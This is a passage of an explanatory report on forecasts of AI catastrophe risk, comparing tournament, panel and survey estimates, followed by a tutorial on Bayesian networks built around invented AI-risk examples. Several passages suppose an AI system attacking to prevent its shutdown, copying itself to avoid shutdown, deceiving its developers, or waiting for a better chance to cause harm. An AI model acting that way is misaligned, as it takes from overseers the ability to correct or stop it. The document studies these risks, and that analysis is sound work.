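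Different expectations about whether advanced AI would be built in time explain only a little of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070, defining AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or that transformed the world just as profoundly. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median therefore fell from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. When the institute moved the deadline to 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%. These comparisons are rough because only 23 AI experts answered, and the follow-up question did not specify the cause of extinction.

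Karger and colleagues describe four months of discussion that barely moved either side, and the teams' written summaries help explain why. People who expected little danger argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, since millions live in remote places and an AI system would gain little by hunting them down. People who expected more danger argued that an AI system might attack to prevent its own shutdown, or use up resources that humans need, and that it would only have to succeed once. Neither side could settle these points by looking up facts. A participant who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides more stubborn.

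### An eight-week argument between two camps

In April and May 2023, the institute tried a smaller and more intensive format called an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people sceptical of the danger and 11 concerned about it (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two AI experts. The concerned participants were all experts, recruited through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

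The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million. This definition is so strict that an AI system could take permanent control of the world without meeting it, provided it kept a few million people alive and the economy running. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, who otherwise shared the concerned group's views, thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general.

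The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The fall therefore does not necessarily mean that the sceptics persuaded anyone.

The two groups understood each other's arguments and agreed about the technology. Both expected that by 2100 someone would develop AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics'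 was 2450.

The concerned group put most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly. This helps explain why their thousand-year estimates for a wider set of harms, 40% and 30%, were much closer than their estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100. But if the sceptics had spread their 30% evenly, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, nearly 20 times the 0.12% they gave for existential catastrophe. They must have expected the danger to start later, or to consist mostly of the less extreme harms on the list, which included AI halving the human population and reducing average well-being below 4 out of 10.

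The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers could change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. In a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the forecasts for 2100 differed by 22.7 percentage points. Their conditional forecasts implied that learning the answer would narrow this gap by only about 5% on average, to about 21.5 points. The institute points out that a question capable of closing most of the gap probably can't exist, because people who expected its answer to bring them together would already disagree less.

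The two groups also differed in which evidence would have most affected their views. The concerned participants would have learned most from progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and the sceptics from new lethal technologies or from seeing AI systems seek power in harmful ways. Neither group would have learned much from near-term economic effects, but both would have learned a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people would see a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence, but it could also be deference.

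### How much more dangerous is rapid progress?

The 2022 tournament and the 2023 collaboration each gathered forecasts for only a few months. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute launched in November 2025, surveys its members every month. It began with 339 experts, including AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Panellists explain their forecasts in writing. A panel median doesn't show how much the forecasts vary. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the early forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

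The ninth survey, or wave, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It used the same 10% threshold as the 2022 tournament and asked about the panel's slow scenario, in which AI is still only an assistant in 2030, and its rapid one, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe in each:

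| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress therefore comes with about five times the risk, both by 2050 and by 2100. Some of the extra risk could come from fiercer competition between companies or weaker regulation, which might accompany rapid progress, so slowing AI down would not necessarily remove four-fifths of the danger.

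Neither column gives an overall probability, which also depends on the chance of each scenario. For example, with invented weights of 20% for rapid progress and 80% for slow progress, the overall risk by 2100 would be 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. A forecaster can't use the panel's earlier answer of 23% for rapid progress as a weight, because it was a forecast of how panellists would vote.

The institute also asked about catastrophes from any cause. In the rapid-progress scenario, the median estimate was 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for AI alone. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in that scenario and about 30% in the slow one. Panellists who gave AI a larger share argued that AI was becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others thought the remaining dangers were substantial by themselves.

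The panel thought a smaller disaster was much more likely. Experts gave a median probability of 62% that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. If such an event does happen, experts and superforecasters gave it an even chance of happening by 2035. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

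Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts about a smaller disaster, although in 2022 they were much less worried than AI experts about extinction. They seem to doubt that AI's failures will grow large enough to kill billions of people, but they don't seem to think AI is safe in general.

Other forecasts in the same wave concerned politics and crime:

- Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.
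- With rapid progress, experts gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.
- Experts expected Americans to report $70 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 with rapid progress, and $46 billion with slow progress. The figure for 2025 was nearly $21 billion.

Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order didn't count as restricting a release, because Anthropic had already released both models.

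### When the panel expects AGI

The eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, covered timelines. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance overall, with a median year of 2047.

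The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would give only a 40% chance that the panel agrees by 2050 that AGI exists. These dates are also for a system at the level of a very good professional, and the panel didn't forecast how long it would take to go from there to ASI.

Since the summer of 2025, panellists had raised their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040. On a ten-level scale of technological importance, experts' forecasts rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Panellists may still have been too cautious. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI models can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the tasks would take a skilled person. The median expert predicted that this length would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a model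 that had already reached 3.1 hours.

The tenth wave, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, covered AI's benefits and produced no new estimate of catastrophe, but it helps show what the experts think rapid progress would look like. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. If progress is rapid, the median expert also expects rich countries' economies to grow 5% a year in 2050, more than double the recent rate.

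That growth rate seems low for a world that would have had AI at least as capable as the best humans for 20 years. Many experts apparently expect poverty, politics and slow adoption to limit what AI can do. Most panellists were probably imagining less dramatic change, so their 10% isn't a good estimate of the risk for someone who expects ASI to transform the economy within a few years.

### Large surveys of AI researchers

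Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its surveys are much larger than the panels but have little structure, since respondents answer once and don't discuss the questions. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the fourth survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses and analysed 1,580 of the 2,052 responses it received.

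When AI Impacts repeated its 2023 question about extinction or severe disempowerment, the median answer rose from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The median probably exaggerates how much opinion changed, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a small share of respondents can move it from 5% to 10%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 researchers gave a probability of at least 10%. If two in every hundred researchers had given a lower number instead, the median would have been below 10%.

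The same researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 one. But when AI Impacts asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, the date was 2098, even though such machines could presumably do every job. The survey's organisers couldn't fully explain the 56-year difference. Wording probably accounts for some of it, and if wording can move a timeline by decades, it could also greatly affect the answers about extinction.

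About 90% of the people AI Impacts invited didn't respond. The organisers also think the survey underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it samples from. A sample of 1,580 greatly reduces random error, but it can't correct either problem.

### Which estimates can be compared?

The table lists the main risk estimates. Sample sizes for LEAP are the size of the panel at its launch.

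| Exercise | Group and sample | Event and deadline | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | 30 AI experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | None | 12% |
| Tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Same | None | 2.13% |
| LEAP, May–June 2026 | 339 experts | Same | Slow progress to 2030 | 2% |
| LEAP, May–June 2026 | 339 experts | Same | Rapid progress to 2030 | 10% |
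| Tournament, 2022 | 29 AI experts | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100 | None | 3% |
| Tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Same | None | 0.38% |
| Tournament follow-up | 23 AI experts | Human extinction by 2100, cause unspecified | AGI by 2070 | 6% |
| Tournament follow-up | 78 superforecasters | Same | AGI by 2070 | 1% |
| Collaboration, 2023 | 11 concerned experts | AI causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse, by 2100 | None | 20% |
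| Collaboration, 2023 | 11 sceptics | Same | None | 0.12% |
| Collaboration, 2023 | 11 concerned experts | AI causes extinction, halves the population or severely lowers well-being, within 1,000 years | None | 40% |
| Collaboration, 2023 | 11 sceptics | Same | None | 30% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, no deadline | None | 5% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI researchers, from a survey of 1,580 | Same | None | 10% |
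| LEAP, May–June 2026 | 339 experts | AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage, by 2050 | None | 62% |
| LEAP, May–June 2026 | 60 superforecasters | Same | None | 70% |
| LEAP, May–June 2026 | 1,400 members of the public | Same | None | 35% |

The safest comparisons are between groups that answered the same question in the same exercise. The two AI Impacts surveys can also be compared with each other, but not with the other estimates in the table, because their question has no deadline and includes disempowerment.

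The first four rows share a threshold and a deadline. LEAP's experts gave 10% assuming rapid progress, which is less than the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave without that assumption. LEAP's estimate was lower even though its panellists, answering in 2026, had seen four more years of impressive progress. The most likely reason is that the institute recruited a different kind of expert, although a sample of 30 people could also be unusual by chance.

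The tournament's definition of extinction is close enough to the collaboration's outcome, extinction or collapse, for a rough comparison. The collaboration's sceptics gave that broader outcome a 0.12% chance, while the tournament's superforecasters gave extinction alone 0.38%, so the sceptics were more sceptical than superforecasters in general. The organisers of the collaboration chose its two groups because they disagreed strongly, so their estimates of 20% and 0.12% describe two camps, not the range of expert opinion.

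*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the word "catastrophic" even more broadly. In a three-round Delphi study in late 2025, 272 experts judged that five of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes even if people took pragmatic steps to reduce them. One of the five was inequality and unemployment, so these figures aren't comparable to estimates of the chance that a tenth of humanity dies.

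### Why do informed people still disagree?

**Who takes part** can affect the medians. It probably did with the Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, and perhaps with the tournament's experts, many of whom had links to effective altruism. The tournament's results on nuclear war suggest that part of the gap between experts and superforecasters isn't specific to AI. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that nuclear experts gave human extinction from nuclear war a 0.55% chance, about 7.4 times the superforecasters' estimate. AI experts' estimate for extinction from AI was 7.9 times the superforecasters'. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and biological risks.

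Selection can also skew superforecasters' estimates in the other direction. They are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so their agreement may make the evidence behind it look stronger than it is. Selection explains why panels have different medians, but not why individuals who have studied the same arguments for weeks still disagree by a factor of more than a hundred.

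**Base rates and causal arguments** explain more of that. The collaboration's sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely, and they tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight, but it also had its own base rate, pointing out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and large mammals died out. The two groups partly disagreed about which past events resemble the arrival of ASI.

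Bayes' rule shows why it is hard to close this gap by argument alone. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic has to multiply her odds by about 200. An argument justifies that only if it would be about 200 times as likely to survive her scrutiny in a world where AI will cause a catastrophe as in one where it won't. Few arguments about the future are that reliable, since clever people have often argued persuasively for things that never happened. A sceptic can therefore find the case for danger plausible, fail to refute it and reasonably stay below 1%. The concerned participant can reply that the sceptic's starting estimate of 0.12% was too low.

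The assumption of slow change has been a poor guide to AI progress so far. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the tournament's participants underestimated AI progress on questions that have since resolved, superforecasters more than the others. This is a reason to distrust their timelines, but it is weaker evidence about extinction, because the two groups in the collaboration already agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100.

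Forecasters also disagree about **how society will respond**, and this is the disagreement that the next few years are most likely to clarify. Some LEAP panellists expected smaller disasters to lead governments to impose protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, while others doubted that the rules would come in time. In the tournament, optimists argued that the risk of giving AI control of critical systems would be obvious enough to stop people from doing it. Pessimists argued that people would do it anyway because it would be so much more efficient.

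Most experts on the panel expect at least one serious AI accident by 2050, so a lot depends on how governments and companies respond. A weak response to a disaster that AI clearly caused should make the sceptics more worried, and a strong one should reassure the concerned group. But neither response would show whether people could control a system much more intelligent than themselves.

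## How does a Bayesian network carry uncertainty from causes to an outcome?

A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe has combined her beliefs about competition between companies, the difficulty of alignment and the quality of oversight, but nobody else can see how. With a Bayesian network, she writes down each belief separately and calculates the probability of catastrophe from them. Judea Pearl's *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning* (2014) lists uses for such networks, from medical diagnosis to speech recognition. Fault trees are simpler, but their main weakness can be a reason to use a network instead.

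### From fault tree to network

Engineers call the failure at the top of a fault tree the top event. All the causes below an "and" gate must occur for the failure to happen, while any one of the causes below an "or" gate is enough. If two causes are independent and have probabilities of 40% and 30%, an "and" gate gives 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%. An "or" gate gives 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 58%, which is the chance that at least one occurs.

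Suppose an AI catastrophe requires both inadequate alignment (40% likely) and failed oversight (30% likely), and happens half the time when both are present. With an "and" gate, the probability of catastrophe is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 6%.

A fault tree also shows the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that cause the top event. *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis* (Portinale and Bobbio, 2013) analyses an industrial controller that processes a signal in three parallel channels and takes a majority vote. Of the controller's 59 minimal cut sets, 58 are pairs of components and the other is the voting device alone, so the whole system fails if that device fails.

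Portinale and Bobbio call the assumption of independence the method's major weak point. In the AI example, a race between developers could lead companies to neglect alignment and resist oversight. The two failures would tend to occur together, so 6% would be too low.

Engineers can deal with this in a fault tree by adding a separate event for a fault that disables every channel at once, as in *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015). They can also split the calculation according to whether a shared component has failed, as in *Modelling complexity in system safety* (2025). In the same way, an analyst could calculate the risk of catastrophe with a race and without one, then average the two. This gets harder as the number of shared causes grows, whereas a Bayesian network includes them in the diagram from the start.

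Any fault tree can become a Bayesian network. In Portinale and Bobbio's procedure, each basic cause becomes a variable with its own probability, and each gate becomes a variable whose table contains only zeros and ones. A component that appears in several places in the tree becomes a single variable in the network.

The modeller can then replace the zeros and ones with other probabilities. For example, the controller has a 100% probability of failing if both of its power supplies fail. If it could switch to a spare that is available 30% of the time, the modeller would change that probability to 70%. *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* (2007) describes Bayesian networks as a generalisation of fault trees for this reason.

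### Nodes, arrows and tables

Each variable in a Bayesian network is a node with its own conditional probability table. An arrow runs from a parent to a child, and the arrows can't form a loop.

Here is a small network with invented probabilities:

- There is a 50% chance of a race between developers (R).
- Alignment is inadequate (A) with a probability of 60% if there is a race and 20% if there isn't.
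- Oversight fails (O) with a probability of 50% if there is a race and 10% if there isn't.
- Catastrophe (C) has a 50% chance if alignment is inadequate and oversight fails. Otherwise it can't happen.

Arrows run from R to A and O, and from A and O to C. The probability of any complete combination of values is the product of one entry from each table:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

For this network, the formula becomes

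P(r, a, o, c) = P(r) × P(a | r) × P(o | r) × P(c | a, o)

The chance that a race, inadequate alignment, failed oversight and a catastrophe all occur is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 7.5%. The chance that there is no race but the other three still occur is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5%. Catastrophe can't happen in any other way, so its total probability is 8%.

| | With a race | Without a race | Overall |
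|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is inadequate | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Oversight fails | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Both | 30% | 2% | 16% |
| Catastrophe | 15% | 1% | 8% |

The overall probabilities of the two failures are 40% and 30%, the same as in the fault tree. But the failures occur together 16% of the time, compared with 12% if they were independent. Ignoring the race therefore lowers the estimated risk from 8% to 6%, even though every probability in the fault tree is correct.

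Every missing arrow is also an assumption. There is no arrow from R to C, so in this network a race can cause a catastrophe only by making alignment worse or oversight weaker. If a race could also cause a catastrophe by another route, such as provoking a war, the network would need another arrow or node.

These assumptions reduce the number of probabilities people have to estimate. Without them, describing four yes-or-no variables takes 15 probabilities, while this network needs nine. For 20 such variables, the full description takes more than a million probabilities, but a network in which no variable has more than three parents needs at most 160.

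### Reasoning backwards from evidence

A network can also use evidence about an effect to revise the probabilities of its causes. Suppose investigators discover that oversight has failed. Across all cases, 25% have both a race and failed oversight, and 5% have failed oversight without a race, so the probability of a race rises from 50% to 0.25 / 0.30, or about 83%. Because a race makes inadequate alignment more likely, the probability of inadequate alignment rises from 40% to about 53%. The probability of catastrophe rises from 8% to about 27%. In the fault tree, where the failures are independent, the probability of inadequate alignment would stay at 40%, and the probability of catastrophe would rise only to 20%.

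Portinale and Bobbio show how this can help someone repair a machine. Before any failure, the controller's input units are slightly more likely to be faulty than its output units (10.6% compared with 9.3%). If the whole system fails, the output units become more likely to be faulty (20.4% compared with 17.2%). The controller has more backup for its inputs, so a faulty output unit is more likely to have contributed to the failure.

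Whether evidence about one variable changes the probability of another depends on what people already know. If they know there is a race, learning that oversight has failed leaves the probability of inadequate alignment at 60%. If they don't know, the failure changes that probability only because it is evidence of a race.

Learning about a shared effect can link two causes that were previously independent. In Pearl's example, rain or a sprinkler can make a pavement wet and therefore slippery. Once the season is known, learning whether the sprinkler was on provides no information about rain. But if the pavement is also known to be slippery, learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely, because the sprinkler already explains the slippery pavement.

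This is useful for interpreting near misses, which Beard and colleagues say are easier to include in a Bayesian network than in a fault tree. Suppose oversight fails but no catastrophe follows. If alignment had been inadequate, there would have been a 50% chance of catastrophe, so its absence is evidence that alignment was adequate. The probability of inadequate alignment falls from 53% to about 36%, below the 40% it was before oversight failed. The probability of a race is still about 80%.

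A near miss can therefore be reassuring about alignment and also be evidence of a dangerous race. But this conclusion depends on assuming that a badly aligned AI system would have caused a catastrophe half the time when oversight failed. If such a system were more likely to wait for a better opportunity, the near miss would be much less reassuring.

With four variables, these calculations are easy to do by hand. Pearl notes that exact updating can become impractical in large, densely connected networks, where modellers use approximations such as random simulation. For models of AI risk, finding good probabilities is usually harder than doing the calculations.

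### Observing and intervening

Discovering that oversight has failed is evidence of a race, but shutting it down for reasons unrelated to AI isn't. If a government closes its oversight agency to save money, the probability of a race stays at 50%, the probability of inadequate alignment stays at 40%, and the risk of catastrophe rises to 20%. If the government instead discovers that oversight has failed, the risk is 27%.

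Pearl (2019), in *Probabilistic Reasoning*, writes an intervention with the "do-operator", as in do(O = fails). To calculate its effects, the modeller deletes every arrow into the variable, fixes its value and leaves the other tables unchanged. In this example, a failure of oversight leads to catastrophe 30% of the time with a race and 10% of the time without one. The effect of intervening is the average of these two risks, weighted by the original probability of a race:

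P(C | do(O = fails)) = 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%

Observing a failure changes the weights to 83% and 17%, which gives 27%. Using that figure to estimate the effect of closing the agency would exaggerate the effect.

An intervention calculation is correct only if the arrows represent causes. In Pearl's example, a network with an arrow from smoke to fire can describe their joint probabilities as well as one with an arrow from fire to smoke, but clearing away the smoke wouldn't put out the fire.

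The same problem can arise with AI policy. In the original network, a race makes alignment worse. Another modeller might think that companies that neglect alignment can release products sooner, which draws their rivals into a race. She could reverse the arrow between R and A and give inadequate alignment a probability of 40%. A race would then have a probability of 75% if alignment is inadequate and 33% if it isn't. Her network would give every combination of events the same probability as the original does, so passive observation could never show which modeller was right.

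The two networks give different predictions for what would happen if a treaty prevented a race. In the original, the treaty improves both alignment and oversight, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 8% to 1%. With the arrow reversed, the treaty improves only oversight, and the risk falls to 2%. People could agree on every probability in the model and still disagree by a factor of two about the risk that remains after a policy.

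*Probabilistic Causal Models*, a chapter of an AI textbook, defines a network as causal if each variable would have the same probability whether people observed its parents' values or set them. Modellers can sometimes test this with experiments. Otherwise, they have to rely on what they know about the subject, and Pearl recommends asking experts which variable responds to which.

A hidden common cause can also make an arrow misleading. For example, distrust between the US and China might cause a race and also make governments less willing to supervise their companies. A treaty that stopped the race without reducing the distrust would improve oversight less than the network predicts. Pearl explains that modellers can sometimes correct for a hidden cause by measuring another variable on the path between it and the outcome, but only if they already have a good idea of where the hidden cause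 belongs in the diagram.

### Uncertainty about the tables

The 8% estimate assumes the tables are correct, but the modeller may be unsure of them. She might enter 50% for the chance of catastrophe after both failures because she thinks the result depends on luck, or because she thinks the true figure is either 10% or 90% and considers each equally likely. The overall probability of catastrophe is 8% in both cases, but in the second, research could reveal that the risk is really 1.6% or 14.4%.

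Touzet and colleagues describe a scale by the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell that separates these kinds of uncertainty. At the second-highest level, an analyst combines all the uncertainty into one curve showing the probability of different amounts of damage. At the highest level, the analyst draws several curves, and the spread between them shows how much the experts or data sources disagree.

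Monte Carlo simulation is a common way to calculate such a spread. The modeller chooses a range for each uncertain probability and says how likely each value in the range is. A computer draws one value for each probability, calculates the risk, and repeats this thousands of times. The mean of the results is the overall probability, and their spread shows how much it depends on the values the modeller doesn't know.

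Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps: an AI system develops harmful goals, its developers fail to notice, and nobody can shut it down. The modeller thinks the probability of each step, given the earlier ones, is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The table shows the possible results, depending on how many steps have a probability of 90%.

| Steps with a 90% probability | Risk of catastrophe | Share of cases if the unknowns are independent | Share of cases if all three steps share one unknown |
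|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 12.5% | 50% |
| One | 0.9% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Two | 8.1% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Three | 72.9% | 12.5% | 50% |

If the unknowns are independent, the mean risk is 12.5%, although half of the cases are below 1%. Most of the mean comes from the one case in eight where all three probabilities are high. Reporting only a typical case would therefore greatly understate the overall probability.

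The mean rises to 36.5% if all three steps depend on the same unknown, such as how good AI systems are at deceiving people. Skilled deception would make it harder to train a system to have good goals, to notice that training had failed and to shut the system down. All three probabilities would then be high or low together. The risk is almost three times as high as before, even though the modeller's uncertainty about each step is unchanged.

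Running more simulations doesn't fix this mistake. With independent draws, 10,000 runs are usually enough to estimate the 12.5% mean to within about half a percentage point, and a million runs would only estimate the same wrong figure more precisely. Touzet and colleagues summarise the problem as "garbage in, garbage out" in their table of methods.

One solution is to add the shared unknown to the network as a parent of all three steps. Evidence about an early step then also changes the probabilities of later ones. If an AI system develops harmful goals, the probability that the shared unknown has its dangerous value becomes 90%, and the probability of the next step rises from 50% to 82%. Another solution is a copula, a mathematical function that specifies how uncertain quantities vary together. It can represent the dependence without identifying its cause, but someone still has to decide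 how strong the dependence is.

Beard and colleagues warn that multiplying together the lowest values of several ranges, and then the highest, exaggerates the uncertainty, because several extremes are less likely to occur together than any one of them. This is true of independent unknowns, but when all three steps share one unknown, the two extremes are the only possible results.

### How the tables grow

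A yes-or-no node with n yes-or-no parents needs 2ⁿ probabilities, one for each combination of the parents' values. Three parents need eight, five need 32 and ten need 1,024. An expert who spent five minutes on each of those 1,024 entries would need about 85 hours to complete a single table. Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*, give the general formula:

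number of probabilities = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ × (s − 1)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the numbers of values the parents can have, and s is the number the child can have. The formula subtracts one because the child's probabilities must add up to 100%, so the last probability follows from the others.

Data can fill the tables for some subjects. Drury and colleagues use a network of heart disease risk factors, with tables drawn from more than 205,000 health records. But they also cite a review of environmental risk models. Of the 69 models whose sources were reported, 18 relied on experts alone and another 41 combined expert judgement with data. There are no records of past outcomes for ASI, so shortcuts that require fewer judgements are especially useful.

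Modellers can shrink a node's probability table by removing or grouping its parents. Removing one yes-or-no parent halves the table, which is reasonable if that parent has little influence. Grouping several parents under an intermediate node is called divorcing. For example, if oversight has six possible causes of failure and three concern government inspectors, the modeller could replace those three with one node, "inspection works", defined by a simple rule. The table for oversight then needs 16 probabilities instead of 64, but it can no longer show that one particular problem with inspectors is especially dangerous when combined with a problem elsewhere.

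**Noisy-OR** needs only one probability for each parent. It treats every cause as able to produce the effect by itself, but with some chance of failing to do so. If wᵢ is the probability that cause i produces the effect when it is the only cause present, then

P(effect) = 1 − Π(1 − wᵢ)

where the product covers only the causes that are present. Suppose oversight can fail because inspectors lack access (30%), because they lack skill (20%) or because a company hides its test results (40%). If all three problems exist, the probability of failure is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 66%. The expert gives three numbers, and the formula fills in all eight entries.

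The formula requires the causes to act independently. With unskilled inspectors and hidden test results, it gives a 52% chance of failure. But unskilled inspectors are probably easier to deceive, so the true figure might be much higher. The basic version also gives the effect zero probability when none of the listed causes is present, so modellers often add a "leak" probability for causes they have left out.

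Noisy-OR fails when the causes have to occur together. In the race example, neither inadequate alignment nor failed oversight can cause a catastrophe alone, so both would have w = 0. Noisy-OR would then give catastrophe a probability of zero even when both were present. Drury and colleagues describe a "simple AND" model that suits this case. It uses one probability for when all the necessary causes are present (here 50%) and another for when any is missing (here 0%).

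**Ranked nodes** represent variables with ordered levels, such as low, medium and high. The method places the levels on a scale from 0 to 1, with low covering the first third, medium the second and high the last. An expert gives each parent a weight and estimates how much the child varies around the parents' weighted average. The child's probabilities come from a bell curve centered on that average and cut off at 0 and 1.

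Suppose the quality of oversight depends on inspectors' skill and the time they have for testing, and skill counts twice as much as time. If skill is high and time is low, the midpoints of their levels are 0.83 and 0.17, and the weighted average is 0.61. If the standard deviation is 0.15, oversight has about a 3% chance of being low, 62% of being medium and 35% of being high. For a five-level variable with three five-level parents, the method replaces 500 probabilities with three weights and one measure of spread.

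This assumes that the levels are evenly spaced, that each parent always pushes the child in the same direction, and that strength in one parent can make up for weakness in another. The last assumption is often wrong in safety work, because excellent inspectors can't do much without time to test anything. Modellers who recognise this problem can use a version based on the weakest parent instead of the average.

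### Missing variables and feedback loops

A network can safely leave out many details. If the weather affects nothing in the network except whether inspectors notice a problem, the table for oversight can average over good and bad weather. Omitting a shared cause is more serious, as the race example showed. If the missing cause makes several failures more likely at once, the network will underestimate how often they occur together.

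Omitting a route to catastrophe also lowers the estimate. Suppose there is a separate 2% chance that AI causes a catastrophe even if alignment is adequate and oversight works, for example by helping someone start a pandemic. If this route is independent of the one in the network, the total risk is 9.8% instead of 8%. Omitting a safeguard raises the estimate. Modellers can't list every route or safeguard for a technology that doesn't exist yet, and they have no general way to know which they have missed more of.

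A Bayesian network can't easily represent feedback because its arrows can't form a loop. A race might cause an accident, the accident might lead to regulation, and the regulation might slow the race. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* gives another example, in which a technical standard changes the incentives for research and then the competition between companies.

Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 11.1*, explain that modellers can deal with apparent loops by including time. Poverty and sickness can cause each other, but sickness this year affects poverty next year. A model of AI risk could have an arrow from a race in 2027 to an accident in 2028, another from the accident to regulation in 2029, and a third from regulation to a slower race in 2030.

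This makes the network much larger, since four variables over ten years become 40 nodes. Modellers can reduce the work by using the same tables every year, but then they must assume that companies and governments will respond to an accident in 2036 as they would in 2027. That assumption is hard to defend if AI is much more powerful by 2036.

### Guessed inputs and precise outputs

Sensitivity analysis shows how much the answer depends on each guess. The modeller changes one probability at a time and keeps the others fixed. The table shows the results for the race example, where the original risk was 8%.

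| Probability changed | Original value | Catastrophe if changed to 10% | Catastrophe if changed to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 2.4% | 13.6% |
| Alignment inadequate, with a race | 60% | 1.8% | 11.8% |
| Alignment inadequate, without a race | 20% | 7.8% | 9.8% |
| Oversight fails, with a race | 50% | 2.0% | 14.0% |
| Oversight fails, without a race | 10% | 8.0% | 12.0% |
| Catastrophe, if both failures occur | 50% | 1.6% | 14.4% |

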